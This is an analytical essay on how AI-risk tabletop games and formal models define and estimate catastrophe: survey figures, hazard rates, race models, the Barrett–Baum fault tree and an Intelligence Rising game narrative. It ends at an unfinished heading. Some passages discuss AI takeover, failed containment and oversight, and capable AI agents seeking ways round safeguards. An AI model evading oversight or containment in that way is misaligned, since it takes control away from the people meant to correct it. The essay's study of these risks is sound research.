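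Engineers estimate risks too small to observe directly, such as one in a million a year, by breaking an accident down into smaller failures that they can count or test. For example, suppose a plant loses outside power once every ten years, its emergency generators all fail to start one time in 1,000, and its battery-powered cooling fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the probability that the plant loses all cooling in a given year is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in a million. The failure rates can come from thousands of tests on similar equipment. The independence assumption is the weak point, since a flood might disable the generators and the batteries together.

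Estimates of AI risk lack most of these advantages. Nobody has a record of thousands of attempted AI takeovers from which to calculate how often each safeguard fails. A terrorist or a capable AI agent might also look for a way round a new safeguard, whereas a pump doesn't change its behaviour when engineers install a backup. Researchers can still measure parts of the problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests estimating how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, and how often they then stop it. But it cautions that results from current systems may not apply to more capable ones.

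### A high risk of extinction is not extinction

Even with perfect estimates, ending runs at a risk threshold would count many runs as lost in which humanity would have survived. Suppose the threshold is 10% and the probability of extinction at the start of a game is 2%, so 20 of 1,000 runs would end in extinction if played out. In each of those 20, the estimate rises through 10% as the danger becomes clearer. If the estimates are accurate, one in ten of the runs that reach 10% would end in extinction, so 200 runs must reach it. The threshold therefore gives a failure rate of 20% instead of 2%, and humanity would have survived in 180 of the 200 runs counted as failures.

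If the starting risk is *p* and the line is *L*, the share of runs that reach the line is *p*/*L*, as long as the estimate never jumps past it. Raising the line to 50% would reduce failures to 40, of which 20 would have ended well. A designer can raise the line to get fewer false verdicts, but the players then get less warning.

One reply is that a collapse in humanity's prospects can itself be the catastrophe, as under Greaves's prospect-based definition. If hostile AI systems have seized every weapon and laboratory, and humanity has only a 5% chance of survival, it is reasonable to say the catastrophe has happened even though everyone is still alive.

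This reply works for a line near 100%, but not for one at 10%. If survival is worth 100 and extinction 0, a rise in risk from 2% to 10% lowers the expected value from 98 to 90. That loss of about 8% is far short of the 50% or 90% that Greaves suggests. Losing half the expected value would take an extinction risk of 51%, and losing nine-tenths would take about 90%. A designer who relies on the reply should set the line at one of those risk levels and treat 10% as an alarm.

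The estimated risk can also rise because players discover a danger that already existed. If a safety test in turn six reveals a flaw that has been there since turn one, the estimate might jump from 2% to 60% even though the actual danger hasn't changed. If the run ends automatically when the estimate gets that high, the players lose because they ran the test. The facilitator can avoid this by recording whether an event or a discovery raised the estimate, and counting only rises caused by events as losses.

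*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly distinguishes the probability of an existential outcome from its occurrence. Even if that outcome is almost certain to follow a mass catastrophe, the probability describes our uncertainty about what will happen. A results table can show both the number of runs that crossed the risk line and the number that ended in extinction.

### The estimator decides the result

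Suppose three experts advise the facilitator, and their estimates of the probability of extinction are 1%, 8% and 30%. The result depends on how the facilitator combines them:

| Method | Combined estimate | Passes a 10% line? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13% | Yes |
| Median | 8% | No |
| Geometric mean (the cube root of the three multiplied together) | 6.2% | No |
| Highest estimate | 30% | Yes |

The mean is the natural choice if each expert is equally likely to have the right probability, but the most worried expert can have a lot of influence over it. On a panel of three, a single estimate above 30% triggers the rule whatever the others think. If the most worried expert in this panel had said 20%, the mean would have been 9.7% and play would have continued. The median resists extreme answers, but it stays the same whether the highest estimate is 30% or 99%. The facilitator should choose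 a method before she sees the estimates.

The same thing happens with real surveys. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In 2023 the median was 5%. If a game set in the present used the mean, the players would lose before their first turn. If it used the median, they would lose under a rule worded "reaches 10%" but not under one worded "passes 10%". The wording matters because people tend to choose round numbers such as 10%.

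About 10% of the invited researchers replied to the survey, and the analysis covered 1,580 people. Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled. The estimates also vary widely. According to Hanania, a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, and in a 2022 chart, experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

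Other prominent estimates refer to different events or deadlines:

| Who | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None given | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Skilled forecasters in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
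| Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, September 2026 | Extinction caused by AI | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |

A designer can't simply average these figures. The AI Impacts question includes outcomes in which people survive, so its figure should be higher than one for extinction alone. Hubinger's and Hinton's estimates cover ten years, which makes them far more pessimistic than a 10% chance by 2100. In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Such a catastrophe is more likely than extinction because it includes disasters that most people would survive.

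International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Hinton himself as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports Hubinger's estimate, along with an objection from Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute that scientific claims must be falsifiable. If humanity is still here in ten years, that won't prove the 10% estimate wrong, because survival was the more likely outcome under that estimate too. A facilitator can still use a panel's estimates to run a game, but she should present the result as what happens under that panel's beliefs.

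A computer model can estimate the risk by restarting a run many times from the current turn and counting extinctions. This removes the disagreement between experts but adds random error. If the true risk in the model is 8%, 100 restarts will produce more than ten extinctions about 18% of the time, wrongly crossing a 10% threshold. Repeating the check in each of ten turns at the same true risk gives about an 86% chance of at least one false trigger. With 1,000 restarts per turn, the chance over ten turns falls to roughly 10%.

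### Building an estimate from ways to survive

Instead of asking for one number, a facilitator can ask how likely humanity is to survive by each of several routes. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
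- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable AI systems that have destructive goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Let *s*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that a technical plateau saves humanity, *s*<sub>2</sub> the chance that a cultural plateau does so if the technical one fails, and so on. The probability of destruction is then

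(1 − *s*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *s*<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *s*<sub>3</sub>)(1 − *s*<sub>4</sub>)

Cappelen and colleagues calculate it for several imaginary people with different views:

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
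| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities makes moderate disagreements much larger. The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each route's chance of success, but by a factor of 6,561 on the probability of destruction. Small changes in the estimates can also decide whether the rule triggers. If the moderate optimist lowered each route's chance of success from 50% to 43%, the probability of destruction would rise from 6.25% to 10.6% and cross a 10% threshold.

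Cappelen and colleagues think each route faces serious obstacles, so they reject the strong optimist's figures and put the probability of destruction at 5% or more. By the same reasoning, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of saving humanity can keep the estimated risk at or below 10% only if they give alignment or oversight at least a 50% chance of working when the plateaus fail.

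This method suits a game because the facilitator can update the estimate one route at a time. Suppose she starts with the alignment fan's figures, which give 21.6%. The players agree on a research ban, and she raises the chance of a cultural plateau from 20% to 60%. The estimate falls to 10.8%, still just above the threshold. If they then fund better monitoring and she raises the chance that oversight succeeds from 40% to 50%, the estimate falls to 9%. The players can see which of their actions reduced the risk, and they can dispute a single step instead of the whole estimate.

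The facilitator has to estimate each chance after the first on the assumption that the earlier routes have failed. If a ban collapses because governments are racing one another, they may also neglect oversight, so oversight should be given a lower chance of success than it would have without the race. The number of routes also affects the answer. Adding a fifth one, "something else saves us", with a 50% chance of success would halve every result in the table. Cappelen and colleagues allow for such an addition but doubt that it would justify strong optimism.

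Their "destroyed" includes not only extinction but also a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy that leaves people unable to make meaningful choices. It excludes a world where AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives, which may be how the invented game ends. Because they consider the next few thousand years, a facilitator whose game covers ten years would need lower probabilities of destruction, or a rule that applies to what happens long after the last turn.

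## Drawing the catastrophe at random: hazard rates in formal models

A formal model can use a random draw to determine whether a catastrophe happens in a given run. The model first computes the catastrophe's probability from the actors' choices, such as how fast they develop AI or how many precautions they take. It then picks a random number between 0 and 1, and the catastrophe happens if that number is below the probability. If the risk of extinction is 10%, for example, extinction happens when the number is below 0.1.

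Authors who only want averages often leave out the random draw. If every run has an 18.3% chance of catastrophe, about 183 of 1,000 runs will end in one, give or take a dozen, and using 18.3% directly avoids that random error. The draw is useful when people are playing, because they need to know what happened, and when later events depend on the timing of the catastrophe.

### How a yearly risk adds up

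With a constant hazard rate *h*, a run gets through each year with probability 1 − *h*. It has to get through all *n* years, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>

At a hazard rate of 2% a year, the chance of surviving ten years is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 81.7%, so the risk of catastrophe is 18.3%. This is less than 20% because a run that has already ended can't end again. If both development and the danger stop after five years, the risk is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or 9.6%.

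Stopping development may not end the danger, though. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose AI capabilities can exceed a safety threshold that rises steadily as safety research advances. The hazard rate is zero while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the rate is positive and can grow with the distance. Firms that pause while above the threshold still face the risk until safety research catches up. In the ten-year example, if the systems already built posed a risk of 1% a year after the stop, the total risk would be 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> × 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or 14.0%. A designer who lets players halt development therefore has to specify how halting affects the hazard rate.

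Models in continuous time add up the hazard at every moment to get a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard that lasts a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.12, and the probability is about 11%.

A hazard in continuous time is a rate rather than a probability, so it can be greater than 1. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the hazard from full-speed development rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month. If the final rate lasted a whole month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be 1 − *e*<sup>−1.2</sup>, or about 70%, rather than 120%.

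### One draw when somebody deploys a powerful system

Other models make a single draw at the moment of deployment. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes two countries racing to deploy AGI. If they deploy after *t* years of safety research, the probability that the system is safe is

*p* = 1 − *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>

where *λ* is the speed at which safety research makes progress. Suppose *λ* is 0.2. The risk of catastrophe is then 37% after five years of research and 14% after ten.

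The choice between the two kinds of draw can reverse the effect of delay on risk, so it largely determines whether a slowdown helps in the model. Under a constant hazard of 2% a year that lasts until development is finished, taking ten years instead of five raises the risk from 9.6% to 18.3%. In the single-draw example, the same delay cuts the risk by more than half.

Gan's model separates state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger one. The risk from state hazard builds up every month, so delay adds to it. But safety research reduces both kinds of hazard at every later stage, and in Gan's baseline a year of it cuts them to about 36% of what they would otherwise be. Under those assumptions, slowing down reduces total risk. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would only prolong exposure to state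 hazard, and none of the actors in the model would choose it.

The AI Launch Game, a press-your-luck game for four to eight players, also draws the catastrophe at random. Each player runs an organisation developing a self-improving program and rolls a die every turn to see whether the program launches itself. A player who always chooses more power faces no risk at first, then a one-in-six chance of a launch, then one in two, then certainty. If four players all continue through the first two risky turns, there is a 97% chance that at least one program launches. A launch doesn't yet mean that everybody has lost, because one player makes a final roll at the end to decide whether humanity regrets it. The odds of that roll depend on how much the organisation invested in safety.

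### Races in which carelessness helps to win

In most formal models of AI races, the probability of catastrophe depends on how much safety the competitors give up. The best-known example is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety makes a team slower. Only the winner's choice affects the risk:

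probability of disaster = 1 − *s*<sub>winner</sub>

A winner with a safety level of 0.3 therefore causes a disaster 70% of the time.

To see why a team might choose such a low level, suppose each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B 0.5. If both took every precaution, A would win with no risk to anyone. But B could raise its score to 0.5 by dropping all its precautions, so A can be sure of winning only if it cuts its safety to just under 0.3. If B's capability were 0.7, A would have to cut its safety to just under 0.1. In this example, closer competition makes disaster more likely even though the more capable team wins in both cases.

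According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, having more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, information can also increase it. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety that an uninformed team might not have.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the disaster in this model is existential and leaves every team with a payoff of zero, but that the same model can describe lesser disasters. Teams have less reason to be safe when a disaster destroys less. If winning safely is worth 1 and team A wins with a safety level of 0.3, its expected payoff is 0.3 when a disaster would destroy everything, but 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 when a disaster would destroy only half the value. A disaster from which everyone soon recovered would give A even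 less reason to be safe.

It also matters who bears the loss. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), only the teams that took risks lose their benefits in a disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), each team likewise faces its own setback, with a probability proportional to how often it ignores safety. If a team that never takes precautions has a 60% chance of a setback, one that takes them half the time has a 30% chance. A careful team can avoid this kind of loss, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* it suffers too if a careless winner causes a disaster. Individual losses suit a model of failed products or ruined reputations. In a game about extinction, they would let a player escape extinction by being careful, whatever the others did.

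### The most reckless player

In Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, safety depends on how much freedom each player gives its AI. Call this *x*, where a higher *x* means fewer restrictions. A catastrophe happens if the highest *x* chosen by any player reaches a critical level that nobody knows in advance. *F*(*x*) is the probability that the critical level is no higher than *x*. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and those with a higher *x* are more likely to win. Player *i*'s expected payoff is

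[1 − *F*(*x*<sub>max</sub>)] × (*x*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*α*</sup> / Σ*x*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>*α*</sup>) × *v*<sub>*i*</sub> − *F*(*x*<sub>max</sub>)

Here *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is how much the player values winning, and *α* is how much an advantage in *x* improves the chance of winning. A catastrophe lowers every player's payoff by 1.

The risk depends only on the highest *x*, so a player below that level can loosen its restrictions up to that level and improve its chance of winning without adding any risk. In equilibrium (a set of choices that no player wants to change alone), all the players therefore choose the same *x*, however much they differ in their fear of catastrophe. The player who values winning most determines which levels are stable, because that player is the most tempted to go higher.

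Polborn works out the probability of catastrophe when *F* rises in a straight line. With *N* players, the least risky equilibrium gives

1 / [1 + *N*<sup>2</sup>/(*N* − 1) × (1 + *v*/*N*)/(*αv*)]

where *v* is the highest value that any player puts on winning. For two players with *v* = 0.1, who care ten times as much about avoiding catastrophe as about winning, the formula gives 6.7% when *α* is 3 and 42% when *α* is 30. Even a small prize can therefore lead to a large risk if a slight advantage is likely to decide the contest. Those are the better outcomes, since another equilibrium always exists in which nobody imposes any restrictions.

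Polborn allows the catastrophe to be something less than extinction, such as AI rapidly replacing most jobs. If each player loses 0.1 instead of 1, the effect on behaviour is the same as raising *v* from 0.1 to 1, so with *α* = 3 the probability of catastrophe rises from 6.7% to 33%. The milder catastrophe would therefore look worse if only the failure rate were reported, even though the expected loss halves, from 0.067 to 0.033.

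Polborn argues that two competitors are the worst case, because a small increase in *x* is less likely to decide who wins when there are more. For ten players with *v* = 0.1 and *α* = 3, the formula gives a risk of 2.6%. But the formula accounts only for small changes in *x*, and at that level a player would gain by doubling *x*. Requiring that large jumps also be unprofitable raises the risk to about 3.4%, still only half the risk with two players.

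Gan finds the reverse. In that model's baseline, three racing labs have a 75% chance of catastrophe and four have 81%. The results differ because the models combine individual choices into a shared risk in different ways. In Polborn's model, a player who goes above the others' level is responsible for all of the extra risk. In Gan's baseline, each lab contributes an equal share of the industry's hazard, so when a lab is added, each one is responsible for less of the total. A designer should ask whether the catastrophe would come from the single most reckless company or could come from any of them before using either model to decide whether a third AI company would be dangerous.

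The draw in Polborn's model also differs from a yearly hazard because the critical level is fixed from the start, though the players don't know it. If the world survives a given *x* this year, the same *x* is safe next year, whereas under a yearly hazard a society that changes nothing faces the danger again every year.

### When a bigger disaster doesn't slow the race

Tan's model gives a more extreme result, in which the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the race. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, *S* the share of the value that goes to the country that comes second, and *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each country. The payoffs are

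leader: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − *p*)*D*, is the same for both. A country prefers to lead when the first payoff exceeds the second, so the term cancels, and the country deploys as soon as

*V* > *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*p*]

Suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), deployment costs 10, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. The table compares the value at which a country deploys with the values that would justify deployment.

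| Cost of catastrophe to each country | Value at which a racing country deploys | Value at which the leader breaks even | Value at which the two countries together break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |
| 10,000 | 12.5 | 2,512.5 | 5,012.5 |

Tan calls the gap between the second and third columns the "suicide region". A country in that gap deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first. The gap widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

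Tan's *D* can stand for anything from economic collapse to the end of humanity. Because *D* cancels out whatever its size, the race is just as fast with a partial or recoverable disaster as with a total one. Tan therefore predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows how dangerous AI is, won't slow the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs.

An unequal loss does delay the leader. If the leader would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe and the follower 900, the leader waits until AGI is worth 37.5 instead of 12.5. Tan's proposed penalty for a country that deploys unsafe AGI works the same way. In a winner-takes-all race, a penalty of 2*D* makes the leader wait for the value in the last column. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the loss from global ruin, but thinks a smaller penalty would still help. *The Suicide Region* (Tan 2025), an earlier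 draft of the same paper, has a different formula, which gives a required penalty of zero in a winner-takes-all race. A game built on this model should use the later version.

The harm from a catastrophe cancels out because Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy an equally dangerous system now, so waiting doesn't make anyone safer. If waiting could persuade the rival to wait too, both would gain time for safety research, and the harm would again affect a country's decision.

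Fudenberg and Koh's firms can do this because they observe each other's progress and can change speed at any time. The firms race when the hazard is low and restrain themselves when it is high, because racing is then no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, either can happen. Greater danger therefore encourages restraint, the opposite of its effect in Tan's suicide region. A disaster in this model permanently ends both firms' profits. If profits resumed after a few years, the firms would lose less and have less reason to hold back.

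The two results conflict less than they appear to. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring would let a leader pause to work on safety while its rival was far behind. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while. A designer can therefore choose between the models partly based on what the players know about one another. If each player sees the others' progress every turn, it would be odd to assume that waiting achieves nothing.

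### How much risk a planner would accept for growth

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) leaves out the race and asks when society should continue with AI that increases both economic growth and the risk of extinction. Markus' Academy (2025) summarises a lecture by Jones describing two models in which a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker acting for everyone, chooses whether to use such AI.

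A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such a choice works. AI makes consumption grow by a rate *g* each year and causes extinction at a hazard rate *h*. The planner can switch it off at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk. If consumption is *c* times today's level and gives people well-being *u*(*c*), one more year of AI adds about *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) to well-being and puts *h* × *u*(*c*) at risk. The planner should stop when the two are equal, which is when

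*u*(*c*) / [*c* × *u*′(*c*)] = *g* / *h*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It normally rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra spending.

Suppose *g* is 8%, *h* is 1%, and a year of life is worth five years of consumption today. The planner should continue until it is worth eight. How long that takes depends on the shape of *u*:

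- If *u*(*c*) = 5 + ln *c*, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The planner runs AI for 37.5 years, makes people 20 times richer, and accepts a 31% risk of extinction.
- If *u*(*c*) = 6 − 1/*c*, well-being can never exceed 6, so extra wealth soon adds very little. The planner stops after about five years, when people are 50% richer, and accepts a risk of about 5%.

Both planners face the same technology and start from the same value of life. They differ only in how much they gain from becoming very rich, yet the chance of catastrophe in their runs differs by a factor of six.

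The catastrophe here is extinction. If it instead permanently halved people's well-being, could happen only once, and left growth unaffected, the first planner would never stop, and the second would continue for about 14 years instead of five. Both would tolerate still more risk if society could recover from the loss. A designer who replaces extinction with a milder disaster therefore needs to recalculate the stopping date.

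Results like these also depend on correct code. A forum post that extends Jones's work, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, was corrected in August 2025 because its program had returned answers that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. The corrected version recommends pausing AI in some cases.

### A fault tree with an undefined catastrophe

Nuclear engineers use diagrams called fault trees to break an accident down into smaller failures. The accident is at the top, and gates connect it to the events below that lead to it. An AND gate requires all the events below it to happen, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent. An OR gate requires only one of them. The formula for a yearly hazard describes an OR gate, since a catastrophe in any one year is enough.

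Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built such a tree for AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. The catastrophe requires six conditions, all joined by AND gates. Three of them put the AI in a position to dominate humanity:

- Self-improvement can produce superintelligence.
- People build an AI that can start the process.
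- Containment fails.

The other three make it use that position to cause harm:

- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, because many of them are highly uncertain. If the six conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance, the risk would be 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or 1.6%. At 80% each, it would be 26%. A shared cause would make the risk higher than these figures, as with a nuclear plant's backup systems. For example, a company in a hurry might neglect both containment and safe goals.

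They call themselves "intentionally mute" about what qualifies as a major global catastrophe, which they regard as a difficult moral question. People with different values can therefore use the same tree, but a program can't run it until somebody supplies a definition. They make one exception by not counting loss of control to a superintelligence as a catastrophe by itself. They adopt this only as a starting point and acknowledge that people may disagree.

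That exception has a large effect because the first three conditions are enough for humans to lose control. If a designer counts permanent disempowerment as an endpoint and assumes that the loss of control is permanent, the last three conditions are no longer needed. With each remaining condition at 50%, the risk rises from 1.6% to 12.5%. Counting milder, recoverable harm would have a smaller effect because it would make only the last three conditions easier to meet. The tree would still exclude any disaster caused by an AI that couldn't dominate humanity.

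The tree contains no payoffs, so the catastrophe doesn't leave the actors any worse off in the model, and the tree can't be used to predict whether they will be careful. But it can show where a safeguard would help. Barrett and Baum consider several, including review boards for risky research and restrictions built into the AI. Because the probabilities multiply, a safeguard that halves the chance of any one condition halves the total risk, as long as it doesn't affect the others.

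### The author supplies the risk

Every model in this section contains a catastrophe because its author put one there. With a hazard rate of 2% a year, about 18% of ten-year runs will end in catastrophe, and with a rate of zero, none will. Running the model a million times would give a more precise estimate of the consequences of the 2% rate, but no evidence that the rate is right or that AI is dangerous.

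Polborn writes that physicists on the Manhattan Project wanted a probability of catastrophe for a real decision, because some of them worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would not go ahead if the chance was more than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy". Any given simulation would show the atmosphere either igniting or not, so the uncertainty was about whether the physicists had the right model. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, had the wrong model, and its yield was two and a half times what they had calculated.

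The defence of these models is that they show which policy would reduce the risk most if the risk is real. An engineer can compare two sprinkler systems by simulating a fire, without claiming that the building will burn down. Gan takes this approach, describing the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of catastrophe risk. In the baseline, three racing labs complete the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power they may devote to research, chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, would stretch this period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%. The catastrophe destroys everything the labs stand to gain, but the calculation leaves out everyone else's losses, so 6% isn't necessarily the best level of risk for society.

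Gan also repeats the analysis with a lower risk. If arriving first no longer helped a lab win the commercial prize, the gap between racing and the common rule would shrink by 91% when the risk at full speed is 75%, and by 69% when it is 25%. Someone who doubts the 75% but accepts the rest of the model can therefore still accept that the contest accounts for much of the gap. But the size of the effect also depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes. If each lab first has to take full account of the danger it creates, the contest explains only 39% of the gap at the higher risk.

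Other conclusions depend heavily on the assumed risk. In the growth example, the first planner runs AI for 37.5 years at a hazard of 1% a year but never switches it on at 1.6%. Without evidence about the hazard rate, we can't use simulations to choose between those two policies.

The conditional defence also requires the policy to work in the real world as it does in the model. An author chooses both the hazard and how a delay changes it, and the latter choice can determine whether delay helps or harms. Agreement between models is weak support if they share these assumptions. For example, Gan's paper and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* both take their 18 months and 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the second paper adds no independent evidence for either number.

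## Rulings by facilitators and by language models

Modelers set the chance of catastrophe in a formal model before the first run. In most tabletop exercises, a facilitator sets it during play, often within minutes of hearing what the players want to do. Designers have also started to give this job to language models.

### How Intelligence Rising reaches an ending

Intelligence Rising usually has four teams, which play the US and Chinese governments and two large technology companies. Each turn covers two years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe how a game proceeds:

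1. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, in its own words, and divides its AI research effort among projects. It does so without knowing what the other teams have chosen.
2. The facilitator decides what all these actions lead to.
3. Research advances through a technology tree, in which each technology unlocks later ones. The fourth and highest level leads to "radically transformative AI", which is either AGI or a comprehensive set of AI services.
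4. New AI products have harmful side effects. If the players don't deal with them, global stability falls.
5. A team that deploys radically transformative AI rolls a die to find out whether it is safe.

The structured version that Avin and colleagues described in 2020 tracked "world chaos" instead of stability. It also used dice for research, one for each unit of "talent" that a team put into a project. In the later version, stability starts at 7 out of 10 and can drop to 2 or 3 by turn four. A score that low doesn't end the game by itself.

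More than one team often reaches the top level on the last turn. Each team then rolls separately, and the ending goes badly if any system is unsafe. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 49% with two teams (0.7 × 0.7) and 34% with three.

The online version's written rules set victory conditions for each team and shared loss conditions. But the facilitator decides which moves need a die roll and sets the odds. For example, when the US team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress.

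Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. They acknowledge that the three facilitators varied slightly, including in how they decided the safety of an advanced AI system. Since that decision can determine whether humanity survives, even a small variation matters. Suppose two facilitators see the same amount of safety research and use a ten-sided die. One treats a roll of 1 or 2 as a disaster, and the other treats any roll from 1 to 4 as one. If each runs 20 games decided by this roll, we should expect four catastrophes from the first and eight from the second. Someone who saw only the results might think the second facilitator's players had been more reckless.

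The facilitators also designed the game, co-wrote the review and regularly compared notes, which they say makes their impressions less independent. They completed the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games, which limits how many endings a new judge could check. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, the project page of a Cambridge research centre that helped develop the game, lists five versions for different audiences, so a designer who borrows the game's loss conditions should specify which version they come from.

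### The Singapore Agreement

In one game of Intelligence Rising, the teams were the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. China secretly built up its cyber power from the start. The United States spent six years of game time trying to get all four teams to stop advancing AI, and eventually secured the Singapore Agreement. Under the agreement, the United States would police Alphabet, China would police Tencent, and all four teams would share their safety research.

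The agreement had no arbiter, and companies that no player controlled kept advancing AI. China's player had also left out of the final draft a promise not to hack anyone, and the US signed without noticing.

When China came close to a decisive advantage in cyber power, the US agreed to ignore Alphabet's development of cyber weapons in breach of the agreement. Alphabet instead started working openly on AGI. Riots broke out in the US, and a populist won the presidency. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers with conventional and cyber weapons. The attack left Alphabet with a single unit of talent for its attempt to complete AGI, and the roll failed.

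The US government tried to join a Chinese-led coalition, but the attempt failed in Congress on a dice roll. The president then retaliated with strategic nuclear weapons. The strike didn't stop China, whose cyber power was spread over many places, and the US came close to collapse. China chose to develop the set of AI services instead of AGI and spent years checking its safety. A roll of a ten-sided die then determined that the system was safe, and China used it to cement its rule over the whole world.

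By the game's logic, China won. If the last roll had gone the other way, everyone would have lost. Other catastrophe rules would give different verdicts on the same events:

| What the rule counts | When the catastrophe happens |
|---|---|
| Estimated risk above a limit | Possibly when Alphabet starts work on AGI |
| More than 50 deaths | Probably when China attacks Alphabet |
| Millions of deaths | Probably when the US uses nuclear weapons |
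| The death of a tenth of humanity | Probably never |
| Permanent loss of most people's influence over the future | When China gains its decisive advantage, if nobody can ever end its rule |
| Unsafe advanced AI | Never |

Many entries in the table are marked "probably" because the facilitator's summary of the game gives no death toll. The facilitator didn't explore the aftermath of the war in much detail and assumed that other countries were relatively unaffected. Anyone applying a rule based on deaths would have to make up a number. The deaths would also have to pass the rule's attribution test even though people ordered both attacks.

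The nuclear strike is the most natural answer if "catastrophe" has its everyday meaning. If the designer means an existential catastrophe, China's decisive advantage is the better candidate, because the war alone left most of the world able to recover. Neither event counts under a rule that covers only unsafe AI, so a results table based on that rule would list this game as a success.

The facilitator's rulings had a large effect on how the game ended. The facilitator let Alphabet conceal its plan from the US without a dice roll, and later wrote that there should have been one, but that the move had come as a surprise. The facilitator also gave the attempt to join the Chinese-led coalition a very low chance of success because of the populist president. If the facilitator had given it a 60% chance, the conflict might well have ended before anyone used nuclear weapons.

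The facilitator's values can also affect the ruling. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that over the years they have become more accepting of China winning an AI race, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. In this game, the US no longer had an effective government. A facilitator who cares about that autonomy could reasonably count the ending as a loss, while one who worries only about hostile AI could count it as a win.

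### When a person plays the AI

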